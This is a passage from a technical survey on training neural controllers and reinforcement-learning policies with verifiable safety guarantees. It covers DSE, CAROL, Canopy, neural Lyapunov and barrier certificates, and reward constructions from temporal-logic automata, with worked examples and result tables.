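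This happened with one of their small test programs, in which the network only chooses the branch, as in the example. The training loss steadily fell to zero, but a sound check could prove only 70% to 78% of the paths safe, depending on the size of the network.

The gradient can also fall to zero while the program is still unsafe. If y lay between −2 and 0.5, the unsafe branch would have a probability of 1, and slightly adjusting the weights wouldn't change that. Narrow ranges make this more likely, so a more precise analysis can make learning harder, as tighter bounds often do in certified training. For example, Yang and Chaudhuri trained a thermostat whose starting temperature varied by only 0.1 degrees. With 200 training examples, they could prove 33% of its paths safe, the same as for a program trained without a safety loss.

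The guarantee therefore comes from a separate check after training. It splits the starting states into at least 10,000 boxes, uses intervals to follow the paths from each box, and reports the share of paths it proves safe. The table gives this share for three larger programs. The thermostat must keep a room between 55 and 83 degrees, the aircraft must stay clear of another aircraft, and two racing vehicles must avoid the walls and each other.

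| Program | Training examples | DiffAI+ | DSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 200 | 28% | 99% |
| | 10,000 | 80% | 99% |
| Aircraft | 150 | 22% | 99% |
| | 7,500 | 27% | 100% |
| Racing vehicles | 200 | 0% | 66% |
| | 10,000 | 0% | 99% |

Training on data alone also failed to produce safe programs for the aircraft and the vehicles. The vehicles are the clearest argument for training with a safety loss. Their training examples came from a path planner that avoided walls but ignored other vehicles, so more of this data could not teach them to keep apart.

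DSE took less than an hour to train the thermostat, less than 90 minutes for the aircraft and about 13 hours for the vehicles. DiffAI+ took longer on all three. The networks were small, with fewer than 9,000 parameters each, but the thermostat's 20-step loop has two branches at each step, which makes about a million possible paths. When Yang and Chaudhuri doubled the loop to 40 steps, the share proved safe fell to 36% with 200 examples but was still 99% with 10,000.

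A result of 99% doesn't prove the program safe, because the check left some paths unproved. Those paths may be unsafe, or the intervals may just be too loose. A result of 100% proves the program safe, but only as written, with its fixed number of steps and its own equations for how a room warms or an aircraft turns.

### CAROL: proofs through a learned model

DSE needs code that describes the environment, which a reinforcement learner usually doesn't have. The dissertation *Learning-Directed Systems with Safety and Robustness Certificates* (2025) presents CAROL as the next step after DSE, for environments that are unknown at the start.

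*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) introduces CAROL, a method for training policies that still earn a high reward when their observations are slightly wrong. An adversary may change each number the policy observes by up to ε. The true state stays the same, but the policy may choose a worse action. The property to verify is that no such adversary can lower the expected reward by more than a chosen amount Δ.

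CAROL alternates between learning a model of the environment and improving the policy. To bound the worst case, it passes intervals through the policy and the model in turn. One of the paper's examples has simple enough numbers to follow by hand. The state starts at 1, the policy's action equals the state it observes, and the next state is the state plus the action, plus random noise that averages zero. The reward at each step is also the state plus the action. The adversary can change each observation by up to 0.5. Leaving out the noise, two steps go as follows:

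| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True state | 1 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Observed state | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 to 3 |
| Action | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 to 3 |
| Reward | 1.5 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 5.5 |

The total reward lies between 4 and 8, compared with exactly 6 without an adversary. The lower bound of 4 is exact here because an adversary that always subtracts 0.5 produces that total.

CAROL uses the gap between the ordinary reward and the lower bound, here 6 − 4 = 2, as a robustness loss. It adds this to the ordinary loss with a weight that rises while the gap is larger than Δ and falls while it is smaller. During training, CAROL looked only one step ahead.

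A learned model makes mistakes, so CAROL also widens each predicted state by an error limit that Yang and colleagues measured on test data. They proved that, with high probability,

true reward ≥ computed bound − sampling error − (1 − (1 − q)ᵀ) · C.

Here the true reward is the expected reward under the worst allowed adversary, T is the number of steps, q is the chance that the model's error exceeds the limit on a single step, and C is a number that also depends on T. In the experiments q was 0.1, so the factor in front of C is 0.65 after 10 steps and 0.88 after 20. Yang and colleagues report the computed bounds as certified rewards, before these two deductions, so the theorem guarantees less than the reported figures. The theorem also assumes that the error limit holds with the stated probability for every state and action, which measurements on test data can't establish.

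### What CAROL achieved

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated robots. They compared it with MBPO, the reinforcement learning method it builds on, and with SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, which limit how much a changed observation affects individual steps. The table gives average rewards without an attack and under a strong attack.

| Robot | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
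| Hopper | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
| Ant | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 | 5,697 / 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,687 / 3,410 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 | 3,784 / 3,774 |

CAROL greatly improved on MBPO for Ant and HalfCheetah, but against attacks it was only about as good as the best of the other robust methods. For Ant, its lead over SA-PPO is much smaller than the variation between runs. Its advantage is clearer in certified reward, where its policies consistently had higher lower bounds than the others. CAROL takes about twice as long per step as MBPO because it has to track the centre and width of every range.

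The certificates are weaker than the training conditions suggest. Yang and colleagues trained CAROL's policies against changes of 0.05 or 0.075 but certified them against changes of only 1/255, roughly 13 to 19 times smaller. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, yet the bounds were already poor at 10 steps for Ant and 20 for HalfCheetah. A lower bound on reward also does not prove that a robot never falls. The guarantee is probabilistic, covers only a short period, and depends on a learned model and its estimated error.

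The bounds get looser because interval arithmetic ignores how the action depends on the state, as it ignored the link between the factory robot's two scores, and the error grows at every step. Suppose a state x lies between −1 and 1, and a controller adds −0.5x at every step. The true range halves each time, but interval arithmetic gives −1.5 to 1.5 after one step and about −58 to 58 after ten.

Later methods keep more of that connection. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes each reachable set with a simple formula in the starting state plus an interval for the remaining error. In the example, the software then combines x and −0.5x into 0.5x before computing a range. The calculation is differentiable, so training can penalise large reachable sets. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed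 Verification* (2025) also adds losses based on reachable sets at each training iteration, such as losses for reaching a goal or avoiding obstacles.

Shen and Chou applied their method to quadrotors and to robots that push objects, including on real hardware, and to systems with up to 72 dimensions. If the dynamics come from a learned model, the reachable sets are sound only for that model. With Lyapunov and barrier functions, a verifier proves a condition about each single step instead of following the system over many steps. These functions can be trained alongside a controller.

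### Canopy: a graded certificate as a reward

Canopy, first circulated as *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), uses verification while training a congestion controller. It builds on Orca, a controller in which a standard algorithm, TCP Cubic, proposes a congestion window, roughly the amount of data that may be in transit at once. A neural network then multiplies the proposal by a factor between 1/4 and 4.

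The controllers were trained for two properties. The performance property is that the window must not grow if recent delays have all been long, and must not shrink if they have all been short. The robustness property is that an error of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

Canopy computes an interval for the controller's output and rewards the controller according to the share of that interval that lies in the permitted range. This gives the learner more to learn from than a yes-or-no result on whether the controller satisfies a property, which would almost always be no early in training. Suppose delays are long, so the change in the window must be zero or negative, and the verifier bounds the change between −6 and 2 packets. Six of the interval's eight units are permitted, so the score is 0.75. If training shifts the interval to between −7 and 1, the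 score rises to 0.875, and it reaches 1 when the whole interval is permitted.

The score measures a share of an over-approximation of the outputs, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that the controller acts correctly for 75% of delays. The score also gives no direction for improvement when the whole interval is forbidden. Intervals from 1 to 9 and from 100 to 108 both score 0, whereas DSE's loss would differ between them because it depends on their distance from the permitted range.

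In the main experiments, the verifier's score made up 25% of the reward and Orca's usual reward made up the rest. The learner treats the score like any other reward, so Canopy doesn't have to differentiate the verifier's bounds. When Yang and colleagues trained Orca on its usual reward alone, that reward rose while the verifier's score fell, so the property was becoming harder to prove.

The controllers were tested on emulated links with 18 artificial bandwidth patterns and four recorded from real networks. At each step, the verifier divided the relevant range of delays into 50 slices and checked each one. The ranges in the table cover different kinds of links.

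| Property | What the figures measure | Orca | Canopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth when delays are long | Slices proved | 24–44% | 54–69% |
| No shrinking when delays are short | Slices proved | 14–43% | 67–75% |
| Small response to 5% noise | Steps with all 50 slices proved | Under 5% | 44–70% |

Canopy also performed better than Orca in several ordinary measurements. Its 95th-percentile delay, which only 5% of delays exceed, was 7% to 38% lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29% to 78% lower on links with large ones. But it used 7.5% less of the available bandwidth than Orca on highly variable links with large buffers. When the measured delay was noisy, Orca's bandwidth use fell by as much as 18%, and Canopy's by at most 2%.

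Verification slowed training. Orca completed 29.6 rounds per second, while Canopy completed 6.2 with the range of delays cut into five slices, the setting used for the main results, and 3.4 with ten slices. The verifier runs twice per slice for the performance property, once for long delays and once for short ones.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't necessarily produce a controller that satisfies a property on every input, as the table shows. When all 50 slices pass, the proof covers every delay in the range, but it holds the other measurements, such as throughput and packet loss, at their observed values. It also covers only one decision. Canopy has no model of the network, so it can't prove that delays will fall after the controller responds correctly. Proving properties of whole sequences of decisions would require such a model, and Yang and colleagues note that this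 generally involves strong assumptions about the environment.

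## Can a controller and its proof of safety be learned together?

Proofs that follow a system forward in time cover only a limited number of steps, and CAROL's bounds were already poor after 10 or 20. With a certificate, such as a Lyapunov or barrier function, a proof can cover runs of any length, provided every possible step satisfies a condition on the certificate. Researchers now often train the certificate as a neural network, together with the controller.

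### Three kinds of certificate

A Lyapunov function V proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a target state x*. It resembles an amount of energy that runs down. For a system that moves in steps from a state x to a next state x′, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give these conditions:

V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 at every other state, and V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some κ > 0.

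Take x′ = 0.5x, the system whose range interval arithmetic stretched to ±58 after ten steps, and let V(x) = x². The target is 0, where V is 0, and V is positive everywhere else. At the next step,

V(x′) = (0.5x)² = 0.25x² = 0.25V(x),

so the third condition holds with κ = 0.75. After ten steps V is about a millionth of its starting value, and x is about a thousandth of its own. For a system that moves continuously, with dx/dt = f(x), the rate of change ∇V(x) · f(x) must be negative away from the target.

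Most controllers stabilise a system only from some starting states, which together form the region of attraction. To prove that the states where V(x) is below some level ρ belong to it, one can check the conditions at only those states, along with whether the next state stays inside the region under study. If V starts below ρ, it then stays below ρ throughout the run, because it never rises.

A barrier function h proves that the system never reaches an unsafe state. It is zero or positive on a set that contains the starting states, and negative on the unsafe ones. In continuous time it must satisfy

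∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ −αh(x) for some α > 0, wherever h(x) ≥ 0.

As the state nears the edge of the set, h approaches zero, and so does the rate at which h may fall. For a system that moves in steps from x to x′, the condition is h(x′) ≥ (1 − α)h(x), with α at most 1. For x′ = 0.5x and a safe set from −1 to 1, the function h(x) = 1 − x² works, because h(x′) = 1 − 0.25x² is never lower than h(x). The safe set is then an inductive invariant, a set that the system cannot leave. Many shields also rely on such sets. A barrier function does not guarantee progress, so a robot that never moves can satisfy the condition.

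Random disturbances make the Lyapunov conditions too strict, since one gust of wind can push V up. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, require V to fall only on average. Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, proves that the system reaches a target set without first entering an unsafe set, with probability at least p. It has four conditions:

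- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- The expected value of V(x′) is at most V(x) − ε, for some ε > 0, at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

For p = 0.9 the threshold 1/(1 − p) is 10. The proof uses a theorem that also applies to gambling. Someone who starts with 1 dollar, never borrows and plays only games that are not in their favour has at most a 10% chance of ever holding 10 dollars. Likewise, V has at most a 10% chance of climbing from 1 to 10. Because V is never negative, it also can't keep falling by ε on average forever, so a run that doesn't climb to 10 must reach the target.

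Suppose a gust adds 3 to the state on 1% of steps and subtracts 3 on another 1%, so that x′ = 0.5x + gust. Let the starting states lie between −1 and 1, the target states between −0.5 and 0.5, and the unsafe states at least 3.2 from zero. With V(x) = x², the expected next value of V is 0.25x² + 0.18, so V falls by at least 0.0075 per step on average outside the target. V is at most 1 on the starting states and above 10 on the unsafe states. All four conditions therefore hold, and the system reaches the target before any unsafe state with probability at least 90%. This bound is correct but loose, since the actual chance of reaching an unsafe state first from x = 1 is only a little over 1%.

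### Training, checking and training again

Finding V by hand is hard for most nonlinear systems. The usual way to learn it is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which, like NeVer's repair loop, trains on the verifier's counterexamples:

1. A learner trains the controller and the certificate on sample states, with a loss that penalises violations of the conditions.
2. A verifier searches the whole region for a state that violates them.
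3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the samples and trains again. If it proves that there is none, the loop ends.

Suppose the next state is x′ = x + 0.5x³ + u, and the controller u = −kx should bring the state to 0 from anywhere between −1.2 and 1.2. To keep the arithmetic short, we fix V(x) = x² and learn only k. With k = 0.5, the samples 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 move to about 0.10, 0.31 and 0.66. V falls each time, so the loss is zero and training leaves k unchanged. But the verifier finds that 1.1 moves to about 1.22, and from there the state grows without limit. Once 1.1 is added to the samples, a higher k lowers the loss. At k = 0.8, the next state is x(0.2 + 0.5x²), and the factor in brackets is at most 0.92 in this region. V therefore falls everywhere in the region except at 0, and the verifier can prove it.

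The loss was zero for a controller that fails, so here too the guarantee comes only from the final check, which must be a proof. *PolarNet* (2026) describes methods of this type as pairing a learner with a "falsifier", and says that the controller is considered stable once no counterexample can be found. That conclusion is justified if the falsifier is a sound verifier that has finished its search. If it is a gradient attack that stopped without finding a counterexample, Manganaris and colleagues' warning about falsification applies, and the controller has no guarantee.

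Whether a proof is valid also depends on the region it covers. With k = 0.5, V falls for every nonzero x strictly between −1 and 1, so even the first controller has a valid proof for that smaller region. Training can satisfy the conditions trivially by shrinking the certified region to almost nothing. Researchers therefore add a loss term that favours larger regions.

The loop is not guaranteed to end. If the motor in the example can't apply more than 0.7 in either direction, the state moves from x = 1.2 to at least 1.36 whatever the controller does, and keeps growing. No certificate then exists, so the verifier will always find a counterexample. Even if a certificate exists, the chosen network may be too small to represent it, or correcting one violation may create another. The verifier may also be too slow or too imprecise to verify a valid certificate. Žikelić and colleagues' algorithm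 returns "Unknown" when its time runs out.

### Early results on small systems

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) used this loop for continuous-time systems. Training starts from the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller computed by treating the system as linear near its target. Gradient descent then adjusts the controller and a Lyapunov network. The learned controllers were almost always linear, so neural networks were used mostly for the proof. The certified regions of attraction were 300% to 600% larger than those of the linear-quadratic regulator.

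Their verifier was dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas over real numbers. dReal allows a small numerical tolerance, so it may return spurious counterexamples, as NeVer's solver did, but it is reliable when it rules out violations.

Checking took far less time than training. The paper gives its times without a unit, probably seconds. Training took 25.5 and checking 0.6 for an inverted pendulum with two state variables, 6,000 and 458 for a two-link balancing robot with four, and 1,455 and 51 for a hovering ducted fan with six.

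The proofs have two gaps. Near the target, V and its rate of change are both close to zero and rounding errors could change the result, so Chang and colleagues excluded a small ball around the target from the proofs. They describe disturbances of that size as physically insignificant. For the two-link robot, however, the ball has a radius of 0.1 and the certified region a radius of only 0.5. For the balancing robots and the ducted fan, they also relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

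Li and colleagues handle the ball more carefully, using two levels of V. They prove that every run starting below the higher level drops below the lower one in finite time and stays there. This is weaker than proving that the system settles exactly at the target, but it accounts for the whole run.

For random systems, Žikelić and colleagues check the expected decrease in V on a grid of states. At each grid point, V must fall by an extra margin equal to the grid spacing times K, a limit on how fast the relevant quantities can change between points. With a spacing of 0.01 and K = 5, the margin is 0.05. A finer grid needs a smaller margin, but halving the spacing for a system with six state variables multiplies the number of points by 64. The loss therefore also penalises networks whose outputs can change quickly, since these would need a finer grid.

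With a limit of three hours per run, the method certified success probabilities of 93.3% for a linear system with two state variables, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for an agent that had to get past two obstacles. An older type of certificate proves only that the system reaches its target. A simple extension of it gave 83.4% for the linear system and 47.9% for the pendulum, and failed on the obstacle task.

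A second experiment indicates that training the controller along with the proof can repair some poor controllers, but not all. Žikelić and colleagues cut the controllers' initial training from 100 rounds to 20 and then looked for certificates. When they kept the controllers fixed, they found none for any of the three systems. When they let training change the controllers too, they certified 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but still found no certificate for the pendulum.

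### Training on bounds

A controller trained on counterexamples may satisfy the conditions and still be hard to verify, for the same reason that adversarially trained image classifiers are. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies certified training to the Lyapunov conditions. Like ART, the method divides the region into boxes, trains on a bound for each box, and splits the boxes that remain unproved. The loss also includes violations at counterexamples that an attack finds.

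For a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, training began with about 46,000 boxes and ended with 29 million, 95.6% of them already proved. The verifier α,β-CROWN then split the remaining boxes until it had proved them all. It can start from the boxes saved during training, which greatly reduces the computation needed.

The table compares verification times with those of a counterexample-guided method that Lujie Yang and colleagues published in 2024. In the last row, the controller has to estimate part of the state from sensor readings, and the estimation errors count as additional state variables.

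| System | State variables | Trained on counterexamples | Trained on bounds | Trained on bounds, saved boxes reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum (large torque) | 2 | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s |
| Quadrotor, full state | 6 | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s |
| Quadrotor, estimated state | 8 | 8.9 h | over 12 h, unfinished | 0.8 h |

Li and colleagues' tutorial reports that, for the planar quadrotor, training on bounds can produce a model that is five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. It gives no times for this comparison, so it is hard to say why the figure is lower than the 80-fold and 11-fold speedups in the table, even though two researchers worked on both papers. Only part of the speedup in the table comes from the network being easier to verify. With the full state, training on bounds makes verification about 27 times faster, and the saved boxes speed it up by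 another factor of 3.

The certified regions also grew, by a factor of 16 for the quadrotor with full state and 164 for the one with estimated state. The larger region in the last row still fills only about 0.1% of the box that Shi and colleagues examined. It is less restrictive than that percentage suggests, because a box 43% as wide in each of the eight directions would have about the same volume. For the region from counterexample training, the equivalent box would be about 23% as wide.

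Shi and colleagues also certified a model of a take-off-and-landing drone with six state variables, and verification took 16 seconds. An earlier method had reported success on this system, but its training stopped working after other researchers fixed an error in it.

Counterexamples are still commonly used. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), which handles systems whose parameters vary, starts with counterexample-guided training over the whole region and then enlarges the region of attraction. Both approaches have trouble with large systems. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they and their predecessors have handled only systems with few state variables, and that verification may be impossible for much larger ones.

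### Reachable sets that turn into certificates

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* trains a controller without a separate certificate network. It computes a box that encloses the reachable states at each step, and the training loss has terms for goals, obstacles and the size of the boxes. Penalising large boxes hardly changed how a simulated unicycle with three state variables moved, but it made the computed boxes much tighter, so a fast verifier could prove more about the unicycle's motion.

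In one experiment, the box for step 23 lay inside the box for step 22. Once the unicycle is in the step-22 box, it can therefore never leave, which turns a calculation over a few steps into a proof for all later ones. But the box was about 5.5 units long and the goal only 1 unit wide, so the proof doesn't show that the unicycle stays at its goal.

The largest test was a quadrotor with six state variables, whose boxes avoided two obstacles over 20 steps. The paper reports no verification times. The penalties are soft, so training may end with a controller that violates the specification. The paper suggests two remedies from *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024), by Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik. One is to compute reachable sets over several steps at a time. The other is to train different controllers for different parts of the starting region, so that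 no single controller has to be provably safe from the whole region.

### What the proof needs to know about the system

These conditions refer to the next state or the rate of change, so checking them requires knowing the system's dynamics, or at least bounds on them. Chang and colleagues give their algorithm the equations of motion, and Shi and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known. Žikelić and colleagues also need the distribution of the random disturbances and a limit on how fast the dynamics can change from one state to another. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik represent the dynamics with a neural network, so their proofs, like CAROL's, depend on the error of a model.

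*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) presents a method for systems whose equations are not known. The method learns the dynamics from data, then tightens the Lyapunov conditions to allow for the learned model's error. The proof compares each unsampled state with the nearest sample, so it requires a known bound on how much the true dynamics can vary between the two.

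An error bound also weakens what the certificate can prove. Suppose the learned model is x′ = 0.5x, but the true next state may differ from it by up to 0.1. In the worst case, the distance from zero goes from |x| to 0.5|x| + 0.1, which is a decrease only if |x| > 0.2. The function V(x) = x² then proves that the state approaches the range from −0.2 to 0.2 and can't leave it after entering, but not that it settles at 0.

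## How does a temporal-logic formula become a reward?

Certificates require knowledge of the dynamics, which a reinforcement learner often doesn't have, and the learner's task may have several stages. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to turn an LTL formula into a reward, so that an ordinary learning algorithm finds a policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula.

### From formula to product

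Take the requirement "eventually reach the goal and never enter the hazard", which in LTL is

F goal and G not hazard.

A three-state automaton can track it. After each move, the software reads the labels of the robot's new position and updates the automaton.

| Automaton state | Meaning | Next state at the goal | Next state at the hazard | Next state elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | Goal not reached yet | q₁ | q₂ | q₀ |
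| q₁ | Goal reached, no hazard so far | q₁ | q₂ | q₁ |
| q₂ | Hazard entered | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ |

The accepting state is q₁. A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton enters q₁ and never leaves.

The next step combines the automaton with the MDP. Each state of this product is a pair (s, q), where s is the robot's position and q is the automaton's state. The transition probabilities come from the original MDP:

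P((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if the labels of s′ take the automaton from q to q′, and 0 otherwise.

A grid of 20 cells gives 60 pairs. Learning on the product doesn't require the probabilities. The learner acts in the real environment, runs the automaton alongside, and treats the current pair as its state. Including the automaton state also gives the policy the memory it needs: in the same cell, the robot can head for the goal while the automaton is in q₀ and keep away from the hazard once the automaton is in q₁.

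The last step is to reward the pairs that contain an accepting state. A run that reaches the goal and avoids the hazard then receives rewards forever, while a run that enters the hazard stops receiving them. The difficult part is choosing the size of the rewards and how to add them up over time so that the policy with the highest total is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

### Accepting runs that never end

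An automaton for finite sequences accepts a sequence if it ends in an accepting state. An infinite run has no end, so a Büchi automaton instead accepts a run that visits accepting states infinitely often. For example, Manganaris and colleagues give a three-state Büchi automaton for the part of their office robot's formula that requires the robot to keep visiting two offices forever. The automaton returns to its accepting state each time the robot has visited both, so it accepts exactly the runs in which the robot visits both offices infinitely often.

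Some formulas cannot be expressed by a deterministic Büchi automaton, in which every observation leads to exactly one next state. One of them is "F G up", which requires a pole to stay upright from some moment on. Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton existed for it. If the pole stays up for long enough, the automaton must reach an accepting state. If the pole then falls once, stays up until the automaton reaches an accepting state again, and repeats this forever, the automaton accepts the run although the pole keeps falling.

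A Rabin automaton solves this problem with pairs of sets, one good and one bad. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. For "F G up", the good set contains the moments when the pole is up, and the bad set contains the moments when it is down.

In a finite product, a run under a fixed policy eventually settles, with probability 1, into a group of states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves. Only this group determines whether the automaton accepts the run, so the task is to maximise the probability of settling in an accepting group. Standard algorithms can do this in polynomial time if the transition probabilities are known, but a learner has to do it from samples.

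### Rewards from Rabin pairs

In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) gave a positive reward to the good states of a Rabin pair and a negative reward to the bad ones. When there were several pairs, they ran the learner once for each and checked which resulting policies satisfied the formula. In their theorem, they assume that some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. They claim that, for at least one pair, any algorithm that maximises the discounted reward will find such a policy if the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty for bad states is large enough.

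Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, published two counterexamples to this claim. (The omega-regular objectives of the title are those that such automata can express, which include every LTL formula.)

The first is a grid of four cells. The robot starts in one corner, with one goal beside it, a second goal below it and a hazard diagonally opposite. It can either rest or go. Going moves it along its row with probability p and along its column otherwise. The formula requires the robot to reach one of the goals, stay there forever and never enter the hazard, which it can always do by going once and then resting.

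But the two goals belong to different Rabin pairs, so each reward favours only one of them. Suppose p = 0.5 and the robot is learning from the reward for the first goal. If it lands on the second goal, it does better by going again, which takes it back to the start half the time and into the hazard the other half. Its chance x of ending at the first goal satisfies

x = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × x,

so x = 2/3. The policy that maximises this reward enters the hazard in a third of its runs, and by symmetry the other reward is no better.

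The second counterexample has a single pair with no bad states. A reward for each accepting visit favours frequent visits, but the formula requires only that the visits never stop. Suppose one policy always makes an accepting visit every ten steps, and another has a 50% chance of making one at every step forever and a 50% chance of never making any. The first policy always satisfies the formula but earns 0.1 per step on average, while the second earns 0.5.

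### Letting the learner guess

Hahn and colleagues' solution uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has two parts. The first has no accepting states or transitions, and the second is deterministic. At some point the automaton jumps from the first part to the second. For "F G up", the jump amounts to a guess that the pole will stay up from then on, and a single fall afterwards sends the automaton into a trap state.

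The learner treats the jump as an extra action. If it jumps too early, a satisfying run may count as a failure, but a violating run never counts as a success. The learner can avoid this mistake by waiting until the run has settled. Büchi automata without this structure may require guesses that depend on future events, which no policy can know. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also uses limit-deterministic automata because both Rabin and general Büchi automata cause difficulties in reinforcement learning.

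Hahn and colleagues remove the preference for frequent visits by adding a final state to the product. Each accepting transition leads there with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as before. The learner earns a reward only for reaching the final state. A run that keeps making accepting transitions eventually reaches it with probability 1, however rare those transitions are.

A run can also reach the final state after a few accepting transitions that were about to stop, so ζ has to be close to 1. Hahn and colleagues proved that every finite MDP has a threshold below 1 such that, for any ζ above it, a policy that maximises the probability of reaching the final state also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. It is enough that

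(1 − ζ) · f < d,

where f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles, and d is the gap in success probability between the best policies and the next best. If f = 20 and d = 0.1, any ζ above 0.995 works. Both f and d depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. If some policy succeeds with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory.

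In practice, a low ζ can mislead the learner. In one test model, the learner chooses between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions throughout but ends in failure, and the second has none until it ends in success. If the first chain has 20 accepting transitions and ζ = 0.5, a run on it reaches the final state with probability 0.999999, which sampling can't distinguish from 1. At ζ = 0.99, the probability is 0.18. With a low ζ, the learner still rated the two chains as equally good after 20,000 episodes. But a high ζ makes rewards rare. At ζ = 0.9999, a successful run needs 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it earns a reward. On 21 small models, the largest with 122 states, the learned probabilities matched those from a model checker that was given the whole MDP.

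Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that without discounting, the common Q-learning algorithm can get stuck, because if all its estimates start at 1, they may be consistent with one another and never decrease. They credit Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018) with the first reward based on a limit-deterministic automaton, but note that learning with this reward can also fail to find a policy that succeeds with probability 1 when one exists.

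One method uses two discount factors. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts everything after it by γ_B. All other states give no reward and discount by γ, which is much closer to 1. As both factors approach 1, with 1 − γ shrinking faster than 1 − γ_B, the value of every policy approaches its probability of satisfying the formula. Once γ passes some threshold below 1 in a finite MDP, the policy with the highest value is therefore also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

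In the earlier example, the policy with one accepting visit every ten steps has a value, measured at an accepting state, of

(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γ⁹).

This is 0.10 when both factors are 0.99, well below the riskier policy's 0.5. It rises to 0.99 with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the settings Bozkurt and colleagues used.

In one of their tests, the shortest way to a safe cell carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe one. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned a route that avoids the unsafe cells with probability 1. In another test, a nursery robot had to check on a baby, return to its charger, notify an adult if the baby woke, and obey several related rules. The automaton for this task had 47 states, so its product with a grid of only 20 cells had 940 states.

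### How discounting distorts the goal

The thresholds are necessary because discounting favors faster routes, but speed isn't part of the formula. Suppose route A always reaches the goal in 10 steps, while route B takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.9. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, discounted once per step.

| Discount factor | Value of route A | Value of route B | Higher value |
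|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | B |
| 0.99 | 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 | A |

Route A is the better way to satisfy "eventually reach the goal", but it has a higher discounted return than route B only if the discount factor is above about 0.988. If route B succeeded 99% of the time, the discount factor would have to be above 0.9988.

The right factor also depends on how long success takes. Suppose route A now leads to a door that opens with probability p at each step. The door opens sooner or later with probability 1, so route A still always succeeds. Its value is

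γp / (1 − γ + γp).

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1, this is 0.908, and route A still scores higher. If p is 0.001, it drops to 0.09, and route B scores much higher. The learner has no access to p, so it can't determine whether a γ of 0.99 is high enough.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of example into a theorem. They constructed a small MDP with a goal and left its transition probabilities open. For any discount factor and any reward, even one that depends on the whole history, there are transition probabilities for which a policy that maximizes the reward does not maximize the probability of reaching the goal. The same holds for safety. This is consistent with the results of Hahn and Bozkurt because their thresholds can differ between MDPs, while the theorem rules out a single choice of reward and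 discount factor that works for all of them.

### No fixed amount of data is enough

A learner that tries to estimate the probabilities first can't know when it has enough data. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) studied this problem in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, using a standard definition of efficient learning called probably approximately correct (PAC). A PAC learner must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of success is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs must grow no faster than polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

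An LTL formula is PAC-learnable in every finite MDP if and only if it is finitary, meaning that there is a fixed number of steps after which you can always tell whether a run satisfies it. For example, "reach the charger within 100 steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the charger" and "never collide" are not.

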